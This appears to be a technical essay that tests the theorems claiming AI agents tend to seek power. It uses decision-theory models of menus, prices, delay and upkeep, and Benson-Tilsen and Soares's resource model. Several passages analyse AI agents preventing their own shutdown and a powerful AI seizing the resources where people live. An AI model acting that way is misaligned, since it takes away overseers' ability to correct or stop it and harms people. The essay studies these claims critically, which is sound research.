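Economists have long studied how people rank menus from which they will choose later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, makes option monotonicity an assumption about preferences: a set is at least as good as each of its subsets. The economist Sadowski gives the resulting formula, in which the value of a menu X is

V(X) = sum over possible future tastes s of weight(s) × (highest utility in X under taste s)

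Suppose a diner will want either fish or steak tomorrow, with equal probability, and gets 4 from the dish she wants and 0 from the other. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 2 on average, and a menu with both is worth 4. POWER is calculated in the same way, with an agent's possible goals in place of the diner's possible tastes.

More options never hurt in this formula because every weight is positive. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, starts from a more general formula that also permits negative weights. Claim (a) still holds for every term, so no maximum falls when the menu grows. But a rise in a maximum with a negative weight lowers the value of the menu, so the longer menu can be worse.

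Temptation gives the simplest case, with one positive term and one negative. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, u is how much a person values a dish when nothing else is available, v is how tempting the dish is, and

U(X) = (highest u + v in X) − (highest v in X)

Let salad have u = 5 and v = 0, and let cake have u = 3 and v = 1.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
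|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cake | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Salad and cake | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Adding cake lowers the menu's value from 5 to 4 because the person still eats the salad but has to resist the cake. If the cake's v were 3, its u + v would be 6, the person would eat it, and the menu would be worth 3, the same as without the salad. In both cases the person would pay to have the cake taken off the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast this with older models in which a person's preferences change between morning and lunch. In those models, removing the cake is not a clear gain because it frustrates the later self. In their own model, the person's preferences stay the same, so removing the cake makes the person unambiguously better off.

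This is enough to reverse a power-seeking majority. Suppose soup is added, with u = 4.5 and v = 0, and one dish is on the left and two are on the right. The agent chooses a direction in advance by comparing the values of the two menus.

| Left offers | Value of left | Right offers | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | Soup or cake | 3.5 |
| Soup | 4.5 | Salad or cake | 4 |
| Cake | 3 | Salad or soup | 5 |

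Each row covers two of the six arrangements, so the agent prefers the single dish in four of the six. Without temptation, it would prefer the pair in four. The right-hand side contains exact copies of the left, and the orbit is complete, so claims (b) and (c) hold. With f as the value of a menu, Lemma B.7 fails at condition 3, which requires salad alone to be worth no more than salad with cake.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume Set Betweenness: if menu X is at least as good as menu Y, the combined menu ranks no higher than X and no lower than Y. Only the most tempting dish then matters, so ten equally tempting cakes are no harder to resist than one. They acknowledge that temptation might accumulate, but set that possibility aside to stay close to the standard model. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation.

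Regret can make a combined menu worth less than either of its parts. In Sarver's example, a diner has to order before knowing which of two equally likely tastes she will have. Beef is worth 4 under the first taste and 2 under the second, and chicken is worth 1 and 4. If another dish on the menu would have been better, she loses K times the difference. A menu with only beef is worth 3, and one with only chicken is worth 2.5. She orders beef from a menu with both, but loses 2K if she turns out to have the second taste, so the menu is worth 3 − K on average. When K = 1, it is worth 2, less than either dish alone.

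A diner may be worse off when chicken is on the menu, even though she orders beef either way. An observer could detect this harm only from her choice of restaurant, not from her orders. Evidence about what an agent picks from a menu therefore cannot establish that extra options are harmless to it.

Sometimes regret does change the choice. *Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) builds on Sarver's model to describe people who are more likely to choose the default when there are more alternatives, because they expect no regret from the default. Suppose the diner's default is eating at home, worth 2.6 under either taste, and K is 0.5. If the restaurant serves only beef, she goes out. If it adds chicken, ordering beef is worth 2.5 and she stays at home. The larger set is therefore chosen less often, which contradicts claim (d). Theorem A.13 does not cover such a rule,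 because swapping the utilities of the default and another option would not swap how the diner treats them.

These models describe people. An agent without cravings or regret has no reason to value menus in this way, so whether the models apply to a given agent is an empirical question.

### Checking a decision rule

Claim (d), that the agent is at least as likely to choose from the larger set, requires four checks when the agent is not a maximiser.

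1. Cross out every outcome that the agent would not find in practice. In the example with 10^(10^10) actions this removes outcomes 3 and 4, and the larger side becomes the smaller one.
2. Establish what the agent chooses among. It may be final outcomes, immediate actions or whole menus, and the count can differ for each.
3. Exchange the utilities of two outcomes and see whether their probabilities change places too. If the agent has a default or a habit tied to one particular outcome, they will not.
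4. If the agent ranks menus, compare the value of each menu with and without the extra options. The salad menu fails this check, 5 against 4.

### What a price does to each rule

Now suppose we subtract c from the utility of both outcomes on the right and leave A's utility unchanged. A swap that moves A's utility to B then gives B that utility minus c. For maximisers, this breaks the pairing of goals. For the other rules, it depends on whether condition 1 of Lemma B.7 still holds. That condition is an inequality, so it still holds if subtracting c makes the copy more likely to be chosen.

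The uniformly random chooser ignores the cost. The minimiser favours outcomes that carry a cost, because it chooses the worst outcome and a cost makes an outcome worse. A cost affects a satisficer's choice only when it pushes an outcome below the satisficer's threshold. For utilities of 10, 5 and 0, each entry below gives the number of the six arrangements in which right is more likely, then the number of ties, then the number in which left is more likely.

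| Chooser | c = 1 | c = 6 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Minimiser | 4, 0, 2 | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2, 4, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 4, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 4 | 2, 0, 4 |
| Boltzmann, T = 10 | 4, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 2 |

For a Boltzmann chooser, the price multiplies the odds of going right by exp(−c/T), whatever the goal. If n priced outcomes compete with one free outcome and all have the same utility before the price, then

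odds of choosing a priced outcome = n · exp(−c/T)

The agent is equally likely to take the free outcome or one of the n priced outcomes when c = T · ln n. Above this price, it is more likely to take the free outcome. At T = 1, the threshold is 0.69 for two priced outcomes, 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million. A noisier agent has a higher threshold, which reaches 69 for a thousand outcomes at T = 10. Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of n, going from a thousand outcomes to a million only doubles it.

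## Charging a fixed price for extra options

A noisy chooser will accept a higher price when offered more options, because each extra option is another it might pick by chance. A maximiser accepts the price only if one of the new options is better than its best existing option by more than the price.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, adding options cannot lower the best attainable value as long as the old options keep their values and remain available "without additional cost". A fixed price breaks this condition because once the agent pays c, every option, including the outcome it had before, is worth c less.

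### The share of agents that pay

Suppose an agent has one outcome and can pay c, a number between 0 and 1, to add n more. The values of all n + 1 outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent's current outcome is worth x. Paying leaves the agent better off if the best new outcome is worth more than x + c.

If x is above 1 − c, this can't happen, because no outcome is worth more than 1. If x is lower, all n new outcomes fall short with probability (x + c)ⁿ, so at least one is good enough with probability 1 − (x + c)ⁿ. Averaging over x gives

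share that pays = integral from x = 0 to 1 − c of [1 − (x + c)ⁿ] dx

= (1 − c) − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

= n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

| New outcomes | Free | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 37.6% | 20.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 80.9% | 60.9% | 40.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| Limit as n grows | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

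When the new outcomes are free, the formula reduces to n/(n + 1). The remaining agents already have their favourite outcome, so acquiring more makes no difference to them, and no agent ends up worse off.

With one new outcome, the share of agents who gain by paying is (1 − c)²/2, which is below one half for any positive price c. If the outcome is free, half of the agents gain from it and the other half are indifferent. With a price, the indifferent half would lose by paying, and so would the agents whose gain is smaller than the price, so a majority is against paying.

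With ten or more new outcomes, the last term of the formula is negligible at these prices. The share of agents that pays is then the free share minus the price, so a price of 0.1 lowers the share by ten percentage points, and adding options doesn't close that gap. As n grows, the share approaches 1 − c, because agents whose present outcome is worth more than 1 − c would decline even if guaranteed a perfect alternative. At a price of 0.5 or more, a majority never pays, however many options are added.

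The price has a larger effect on ratios. With 500 free outcomes, agents who gain outnumber those who already have their favourite by 500 to one, which matches Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-one guarantee. At a price of 0.1, agents who pay outnumber those who decline by 8.8 to one, and the ratio stays below 9 however many outcomes we add.

This ceiling exists because values have an upper limit. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, almost every agent will pay once there are enough new outcomes. With an average value of 1 and a price of 5, half the agents pay once there are about 240 new outcomes. Anyone who argues that a vast number of options will outweigh a price therefore needs to show that the value of the best option keeps rising as options are added.

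### When the average rises and most decline

With one new outcome and a price of 0.1, paying raises the average attainable value from 0.50 to 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.567. But only 40.5% of agents gain, by an average of 0.30. The other 59.5% would lose 0.09 on average, and most of them would lose the full 0.1 because they would still choose the outcome they already had.

By claim (a), the offer itself harms nobody. If each agent pays only when paying is worthwhile, the average is 0.62, higher than if all agents pay or none do. But an average of 0.567 for agents who have already paid doesn't show that most agents would choose to pay.

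The average breaks even when the price equals n/(2(n + 2)), which is the difference between the expected maximum of n + 1 draws and the expected value of one. Half the agents pay at a lower price:

| New outcomes | Price at which half the agents pay | Price at which the average breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

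The two measures differ most when there are few new outcomes, and by n = 100 the difference hardly matters. Turner and colleagues describe the corresponding difference between POWER and optimality probability as the difference between a mean and a "median".

POWER leaves out the reward of the state being evaluated, so it can also fail to reflect a price at all. If the modeller records the price as a negative reward at the fork, the fork's POWER remains 2/3 however large the price is.

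In a variant of the example, an agent that pays must give up its old outcome. The same 40.5% pay, since no agent pays to go back to what it had, but the average after paying drops from 0.567 to 0.40. Whether the larger set contains the old outcome or only a copy of it therefore doesn't affect how many agents pay a positive price, but it greatly affects what happens to agents that end up with the larger set without choosing it.

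### Pac-Man with a price on survival

The Pac-Man choice is of this second kind, because going right for the fruit means giving up the outcome on the left. Without a price, survival wins four of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. Now subtract c from the value of both the cherry and the apple, and leave death free:

| Price of survival | Survival better | Tied | Death better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
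| Exactly 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Between 5 and 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Exactly 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The count changes at 5 because two of the goals assign 5 to death and 10 to one of the fruits. Under these goals, survival is worth 5 more than death before the price is subtracted, so death becomes the better option once the price exceeds 5. Under the two goals that assign 0 to death, survival remains better until the price reaches 10.

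The critical price is the difference between the highest and second-highest values, so it varies from orbit to orbit. With values of 10, 9 and 0, the majority reverses at any price above 1. If all the values lie within the price c of one another, every goal in the orbit favours death, even if we add a thousand more fruits with values in the same range. A guarantee that covers every orbit therefore fails at any positive price, however many options the agent would gain. A majority over all goals together can still hold, as it does in the uniform model with two new outcomes and a price of 0.1.

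Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change how it ranks lotteries, but it makes a fixed price of 5 a tenth as important. A price in units of utility therefore has meaning only relative to a scale, and using the same price c for every goal assumes that all the goals are measured on the same scale. If the actual price is in money or fuel, the modeller has to work out how much utility it is worth under each goal.

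Tarsney identifies a case in which nearly every agent would accept some cost for extra options. Suppose the larger set of lotteries surrounds the smaller one, so that the agent can take any of its old lotteries and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can do strictly better with the larger set, so it will accept some cost to have it. How much it will accept depends on its goal. An agent whose utilities barely differ gains almost nothing from the shift, so no fixed positive cost is acceptable to all agents.

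### Two results that survive a price

The following two results do not appear in the papers by Turner and colleagues or Turner and Tadepalli. Both follow directly from the proof pattern in those papers, which pairs each goal u that favours Small with a goal φu that favours Large.

Suppose each option has a cost that is the same for all goals. best(X, u) now means the highest value in X after subtracting costs. The swap φ moves values from one outcome to another but does not move the costs.

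**If every option in Small has a copy in Large at no greater cost, Large is still better for most goals.** Suppose Small is better than Large under u. Before costs, each option's copy is worth as much under φu as the original is under u, and the copy costs no more, so best(Small, u) ≤ best(Large, φu). The other end of the chain holds for the same reason, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The result needs only one copy that costs no more than the original. Suppose going left, to death, costs Pac-Man 2, the cherry costs 1 and the apple costs 20. Death and the cherry can be swapped, and the cherry costs less, so the result applies however much the apple costs. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, survival and death each win three of the six arrangements, and a tie is enough to meet the definition of "most". The stronger guarantee of n to one requires Large to contain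 n copies, none costing more than the original, and each swap must leave the other copies and their costs unchanged.

A cost that is the same for both options doesn't affect the choice between them. A traveller who must pay the same fare whichever way she goes can ignore the fare when choosing a direction.

**If the copies cost up to δ more than the originals, the pairing still works for every goal whose preference for Small exceeds 2δ.** Here the preference means best(Small, u) − best(Large, u), after costs. Each end of the chain now loses up to δ:

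best(Small, φu) ≤ best(Large, u) + δ < best(Small, u) − δ ≤ best(Large, φu)

The middle inequality holds exactly when a goal's preference for Small exceeds 2δ, so every such goal still has a partner that favours Large. Goals with a weaker preference may have no such partner.

In the Pac-Man example with a price of δ = 3, suppose a goal assigns 10 to death and 5 to the better fruit. Death leads by 10 − (5 − 3) = 8. This exceeds 2δ = 6, so the pairing works. Swapping the two values makes the fruit worth 7 after the price and death worth 5. At a price of 6, death leads by 11, which is less than 2δ = 12. After the swap, the fruit is worth 4 and death still wins with 5. The margin of 2δ can't be reduced in general, because at a price of 5 death leads by exactly 2δ = 10 and the swap produces a tie.

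The same reasoning explains why one extra outcome at a price of 0.1 attracts only a minority. The agents fall into three groups:

- 40.5% pay, because the new outcome is better by more than 0.1.
- 40.5% decline because the old outcome is better by more than 0.1. Swapping the two values pairs them with the first group.
- 19% decline because the two outcomes are within 0.1 of each other. Swapping the values produces another agent that declines.

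Without a price, the goals in the third group would split evenly according to which outcome is slightly better. With a price, they all favor the option that avoids it. A small price therefore reduces a majority by an amount that depends on how many goals are nearly indifferent between the outcomes.

Turner and colleagues hoped that later work would cover sets of options that are "almost similar". The second result does this for sets that differ only in cost, but not for sets whose options themselves differ, for example because one route is longer.

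### Checking a price

Before applying a theorem about maximisers to a choice with a price, work through these steps.

1. Write down the cost of every option on both sides, and use the differences. A price that the agent pays whichever way it goes drops out.
2. Look for a swap that gives each option in the smaller set a copy at no greater cost. If there is one, the majority result stands and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
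3. Otherwise, let δ be the largest extra cost of a copy. Among the goals that favour the smaller set, count those with a preference above 2δ as strong and the rest as weak. If the larger set contains n suitable copies, at least n goals favour it for every strong one. The majority is safe as long as the weak goals number no more than n − 1 times the strong ones.

In the uniform model with two new outcomes and a price of 0.1, 24.3% of agents strongly favour what they have and 19.0% weakly favour it. Since n − 1 is 1 and 19.0 is less than 24.3, the test guarantees that most agents still accept the new options. At a price of 0.3, the figures are 11.4% and 51.0%, so the test gives no guarantee, and the formula shows that most agents decline.

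### Resources that pay for themselves

Thorstad points out that most power-seeking theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues. One of the earliest, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), instead uses a model that includes the cost of acquiring power. The model divides a universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Resources can be energy, matter, technology or anything else that makes actions possible. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

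In the model, the actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent allocates to it, though the agent can always stop, even with no resources. A second rule determines which resources the agent gets back from the region after acting there, so an action can use resources up, return them or produce more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources "are never detrimental" because they only add to what the agent can do. This holds in their model because the agent may leave resources unallocated and carry them over to the next step without charge. An agent with more resources can therefore follow any plan it could have followed with fewer. This property, free disposal, gives claim (b) in its strong form, where the larger set contains the old options themselves. The paper's first lemma depends on free disposal. If the agent adds a profitable activity in one region, it still has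 at least its old resources at every step, so it can continue its plans everywhere else.

Acquiring resources may use resources, so the theorems apply only to activities that meet certain conditions. The basic condition is that the activity is a "cheap lunch", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a sequence of actions in a region where every action returns at least the resources it received and some action produces new ones. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

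Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. But the formal definition requires every action to return what it received, so a panel that consumes energy in one step and returns it ten steps later doesn't qualify. Covering investments that return their resources only over time requires a more general theorem.

A cheap lunch must also be compatible with the agent's other plans, meaning that it uses only resources those plans assign to the same region or leave unassigned. This condition accounts for opportunity cost. If an agent has one machine and its best plan keeps the machine busy elsewhere, an activity that needs the machine is incompatible with that plan, even if it would return the machine undamaged. Compatibility therefore depends on the agent's goal, and only free lunches are compatible with every plan.

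The paper's three theorems make successively stronger assumptions about what the resources are worth to the agent:

| Theorem | What it assumes about the agent and the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent doesn't care about the region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal plan | Some optimal plan takes resources from the region |
| 2 | The agent doesn't care about the region, and the net resources from a compatible cheap lunch make possible a better result elsewhere | Every optimal plan takes resources from the region |
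| 3 | As in Theorem 2, but the agent cares about the region, and the improvement elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it | Every optimal plan takes resources from the region |

Theorem 1 resembles the case of free options in the uniform model. The agent loses nothing by acquiring resources, but it may be indifferent to doing so. Theorem 2 rules out this indifference by requiring that the resources be useful, and it counts only the resources left after subtracting those the activity needs.

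Theorem 3 accounts for the damage that taking extra resources can do to a region. Suppose the agent can achieve 6 in the other regions with the resources it has and 9 with the extra resources. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth 2 to the agent, it takes the resources, since 9 is greater than 6 + 2. If that difference is worth 4, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes them. It still might if doing so damages the region by less than 3.

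This is the same comparison as in the price formula, where the agent pays if the gain exceeds c. But Theorem 3 gives a test for one goal at a time. It includes no distribution over goals and no count of how many pass, so it can't show that most agents will acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to do so, but this also requires judging how many goals pass the test.

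A toy universe made of bits illustrates the model. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, and it weights regions differently. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip another bit. If the agent gives one region no weight and there are enough zeros elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region, or all but one.

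When the agent cares about every region, the value it gives up to get energy depends on which bits it can burn. Suppose there are three bits. One is set to 1 and has a weight of 1, and the other two are set to 0 and have weights of 2 and 3. The agent wants to flip the bit with weight 3, and must burn one of the others to do so. Burning the bit with weight 1 leaves a total of 3, while burning the bit with weight 2 leaves a total of 4. So the agent burns the bit with weight 2, even though its weight is greater, because that bit currently adds nothing to the total and the agent doesn't have enough energy to flip both 0s.

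The exchange rate also matters. Suppose one region contains only ones, and only one 0 remains to flip elsewhere. The agent burns a 1 to flip the 0 if the 0 has the greater weight. With both weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half of all agents would do this. If flipping a bit took two units of energy instead of one, the agent would have to burn two ones, and only a quarter of agents would do so.

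Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to an AI system much more powerful than humanity. They say that anyone who expects such a system to leave people alone, even though it doesn't care about them, must argue that the resources where people live are not worth the cost of acquiring them. They find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other biomass. It also isn't enough to argue that energy is easier to collect in space, because the system could collect it in both places.

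However, the figures measure the energy present, while the theorems require a net gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that people already obtain a surplus from the biosphere, which is some evidence that a net gain is possible. They don't estimate how much of the gain a system would use up in overcoming opposition. The system could carry out both activities only if the second used resources that the first left spare, which is the compatibility condition.

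Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model directly establishes a claim about trade-offs, not that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. In the terms of Theorem 3, such an agent cares more about the region than about the improvement elsewhere. The theorem is consistent with this, but it does not establish how many artificial agents would resemble Thorstad in this respect.

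The model is still more explicit about costs than those of Turner and colleagues, where a modeller has to build them into either the outcomes or the rewards. It separately represents the resources used up, the resources diverted from other plans and the damage to a region that the agent values. But its theorems depend on particular rules for regions and resources, and Tarsney considers these rules too specific to support a general claim about instrumental convergence. One rule is that idle resources need no upkeep. If the agent had to guard, cool or repair whatever it held, leaving the new resources unused would no longer guarantee that it could carry out its old plans.

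## Delay and upkeep: costs inside the Markov model

A fixed price is deducted once, but upkeep such as guarding, cooling and repairs continues for as long as an agent holds what it has gained. Gaining it also takes time. A Markov decision process can represent both delay and upkeep in how its states are connected. Delay is a series of states the agent must pass through before reaching an outcome, and upkeep is a state it has to keep returning to. How much they matter depends on how the agent adds up its rewards.

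### What a long-run average leaves out

An average-optimal agent gives delay no weight. Suppose it receives no reward for 1,000 steps and then 10 per step forever. Its average reward is 9 after 10,000 steps and 9.99 after a million, and it approaches 10, the same limit as if the agent had never waited. A one-time loss of reward at the fork also has no effect on the long-run average, however large it is.

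This is why Theorem 6.13, about where average-optimal agents end up, applies so widely. Turner and colleagues use the same reasoning for a grid world with eleven states in which the agent can settle, one of them representing shutdown. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, shutdown is the best state for one goal in eleven. They conclude that for the other ten in eleven, a sufficiently patient agent takes steps to prevent shutdown, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

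With discounting, delay matters again. A reward's weight halves after about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. A single toll also has some effect again. At γ = 0.99, losing 10 once at the first step is as bad as losing 0.1 at every step, so this toll enters the fixed-price formula as c = 0.1.

Delay can matter even to an agent with unlimited patience. Turner and colleagues distinguish average-optimal policies from Blackwell-optimal ones, which are optimal in the limit as γ approaches 1. The two standards differ when outcomes tie. Take the running example without the hall, so that left leads straight to A and right leads through the fork to B or C. If A and B are both worth 1 and the fork is worth 0, both directions give an average of 1. But the agent spends one step at 0 if it goes right, so a Blackwell-optimal agent goes left.

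Assigning a reward of 1 to three of the five states and 0 to the other two gives ten goals. Under average reward, right is better for four of them, left is better for one, and the other five are ties. Under Blackwell optimality, left becomes better for three of the tied goals, so left and right are each better for four.

### One extra step on the way right

With five different rewards there are no ties to break, and the effect of an ordinary discount rate is easier to see. Put 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 and 0 on the start, the fork, A, B and C in all 120 ways. The start's reward is the same whichever way the agent goes, so it drops out. Dividing both totals by γ/(1 − γ) leaves

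left: A

right: (1 − γ) × fork + γ × (the better of B and C)

Under average reward, the fork has no weight, and going right is better in 80 arrangements while going left is better in 40. At γ = ½, the fork counts as much as everything after it, and going left is better in 70 arrangements while going right is better in 50. The table sorts the arrangements by how A ranks among the four states other than the start.

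| Rank of A's reward | Arrangements | Left wins, average reward | Left wins, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Third | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Lowest | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 120 | 40 | 70 |

Most of the change comes from goals that rank A second. For example, suppose A is worth 0.95, B is worth 1 and the fork is worth 0.85. An average-optimal agent goes right for the extra 0.05. But at γ = ½, going right is worth only 0.925, less than A's 0.95, because the agent has to pass through the fork to reach B.

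This does not contradict Proposition 6.9, whose premise fails here. At γ = ½, the left path has weight 1 on a single state after the start, while each right path has weight ½ on each of two states, so no swap of states turns the left path into a right path.

With more patience the count moves back towards right:

| Discount rate | Left wins | Right wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 56 | 64 |
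| 0.9 | 44 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 80 |

Turner and colleagues point out that the relevant probabilities change continuously with γ, so a strict tendency at γ = 1 also holds for discount rates close enough to 1. For these five rewards, any rate above 2/3 is close enough. Other rewards require a rate closer to 1. With rewards of 8,000, 7,999, 7,980, 7,600 and 0 on the five states, left still wins 70 to 50 at γ = 0.9.

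The two sets of rewards share a pattern. In the second set, the shortfalls from the best reward are 1, 20, 400 and 8,000, each 20 times the one before. Left wins 70 to 50 whenever γ is at least ½ and each shortfall is more than 1/(1 − γ) times the previous one. That threshold is 2 times at γ = ½ and 10 times at γ = 0.9. Rewards with this spacing exist for every discount rate below 1. For any set of different rewards, a discount rate close enough to 1 makes the delay irrelevant, but no single discount rate does so for every such set.

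A smaller example from Turner and colleagues shows the same thing. An agent can receive a reward of r per step immediately, or wait one step with no reward and then receive 1 per step. It waits only if r is below the discount rate γ. For any γ below 1, some goals have an r between γ and 1, and an agent with such a goal would switch to waiting if it became patient enough.

### Returning to the fork for ever

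Upkeep affects average-optimal agents too, because it never stops. Change the environment so that B and C each lead back to the fork. An agent that goes right now alternates for ever between the fork and whichever of B and C it prefers, and its long-run average is

½ × fork + ½ × (the better of B and C)

The agent faced this same comparison at γ = ½, so the result carries over to average reward. Going left is better in 70 of the 120 arrangements, and going right is better in the other 50. Theorem 6.13 does not apply, because going left gives A a long-run share of 1, while every option on the right gives two states a share of ½ each. Corollary 6.14 does not apply either, because A is now the only state in which the agent can stay for good.

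Lighter upkeep corresponds to a higher discount rate. Suppose the agent has a one-in-nine chance, at every step in B or C, of having to go back to the fork, so that it spends a tenth of its time there. The fork then has the same weight as with one step of delay at γ = 0.9, and right wins 76 to 44. In general, spending a share u of all steps on upkeep has the same effect on an average-optimal agent as one step of delay has on an agent with discount rate 1 − u.

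The two costs therefore share a weakness: the guarantee for every orbit fails at any positive level of upkeep. Adding options on the right doesn't repair it. Let there be n outcomes on the right, and space the rewards widely enough, as in the example with 8,000. Left then wins a share of

½ + 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

of all arrangements. Left wins whenever the fork is worse than A, which is half the time. It also wins when the fork has the highest reward and A the second highest among the states after the start. For n = 2 the share is 7/12, which is the 70 out of 120. For n = 1,000 it is barely above one half, but it is still a majority for left, although right offers a thousand times as many outcomes.

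With rewards spaced like this, the shortfall at the fork determines the agent's choice. An agent that must spend a tenth of its time in a state whose reward is 400 below the best loses an average of 40 per step, so it would rather stay in a state that is 20 below the best.

### Independent rewards

As with a fixed cost, a tendency can fail in some orbits and still hold across all goals taken together. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Going left leads directly to A, while going right leads through k states to a choice among n outcomes, and the agent stays in the one it chooses.

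The chance that a uniform reward on A falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. The chance that right is better is therefore just the average value of going right. The states on the way are worth ½ on average and have a combined weight of 1 − γᵏ. The best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average and has a weight of γᵏ. This gives

chance of going right = ½ + γᵏ × (n/(n + 1) − ½)

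For one step, two outcomes and γ = ½, the result is 7/12, so a majority favours right under this prior. In the orbit of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 and 0, the same majority of 7 in 12 favours left, even though the environment and the discount rate are unchanged.

With upkeep every second step, an average-optimal agent goes right with probability

¼ + n/(2(n + 1))

This approaches ¾ as n grows but never reaches it, so Turner and Tadepalli's ratio of n to one shrinks to less than three to one.

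| Outcomes on the right | No delay or upkeep | 10 steps of delay, γ = 0.99 | 10 steps of delay, γ = 0.9 | Upkeep every second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 65.1% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 87.0% | 64.3% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 94.3% | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Limit as n grows | 100% | 95.2% | 67.4% | 75% |

In the table, upkeep is the same however many options the agent keeps. If instead each option takes up a twentieth of the agent's time, the chance of going right rises from 65% with two options to 75% with five or six. It then falls to 70% with ten and 50% with twenty, when upkeep takes all the agent's time.

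Turner and colleagues prove that delay lowers POWER by the same formula, with the average reward in place of ½ and the POWER of the later state in place of n/(n + 1). Delay can therefore reverse a ranking by POWER. With uniform rewards, a state that leads to three outcomes after one forced step has more POWER than one that leads to two outcomes immediately only if γ is above 2/3. Reversible moves change POWER much less. If two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

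The formula also quantifies "no matter how complex". Suppose preventing shutdown takes 100 steps and then leaves the agent free to choose among the other ten states. At γ = 0.999, 87% of goals favour prevention, which is fairly close to ten elevenths (91%). At γ = 0.99, 65% do.

All these figures assume that the agent earns as much on the way, on average, as in any other state. That is often unrealistic, because many goals give no reward for travelling or doing repairs. If no agent gets any reward in the k states on the way, the chance of going right is γᵏ × n/(n + 1). In the shutdown example at γ = 0.99, this chance falls from 65% to 33%, so most agents would accept shutdown. If upkeep takes every second step and earns nothing, the chance is n/(2(n + 1)), which is below one half for every n. Upkeep that earns nothing therefore turns the majority against the larger set, which no amount of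 delay or upkeep can do when every state's reward is an independent uniform draw.

Changing the shape of the reward distribution can also reverse the majority. Turner and colleagues prove that even when rewards are independent and identically distributed, the layout does not always determine which action is more often optimal. In one of their examples, going up leads straight to a state where the agent stays, and going right leads through two states to a choice between two outcomes. High rewards are more common than low ones (the chance of a reward below x is x²), and γ is 0.12. They report that going up is optimal for about 91% of goals, but calculating the probability gives about 51%. With γ this low, the first state on the right has 88% of the weight, so the choice is almost a comparison between two single states with the same reward distribution. The example still supports their claim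 by a small margin, because most agents go up although going right leads to more POWER, whereas with uniform rewards 50.2% would go right.

### More power by a longer road

In the cases so far, the agent has had to wait to reach the larger set of options. In other environments, the agent can reach the larger set quickly, but going through it is a slower route to outcomes that the agent can also reach directly. This explains why, in one environment, Turner and colleagues find that the action leading to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal less often (1/3 against 2/3).

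The following layout produces all four numbers. Going north leads to a state where the agent can either stay for good or move on to a junction. Going north-east leads straight to the junction, where the agent chooses between two final states. Rewards are independent and uniform, and γ approaches 1. From the northern state, the agent can settle in any of three places, and the best of three draws averages 3/4. From the junction, it can settle in either of two, and the best of two draws averages 2/3. But only the one agent in three that likes the northern state best has a reason to go north. The others prefer one of the final states, and going north would delay them by a step in a place they like less.

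That one-step delay makes no difference to an average-optimal agent. Going north would be optimal for every goal, because all three places remain within reach, while going north-east would be optimal for only two thirds of goals. At any discount rate below 1, the delay makes the smaller set of options optimal for twice as many goals as the larger set that contains it.

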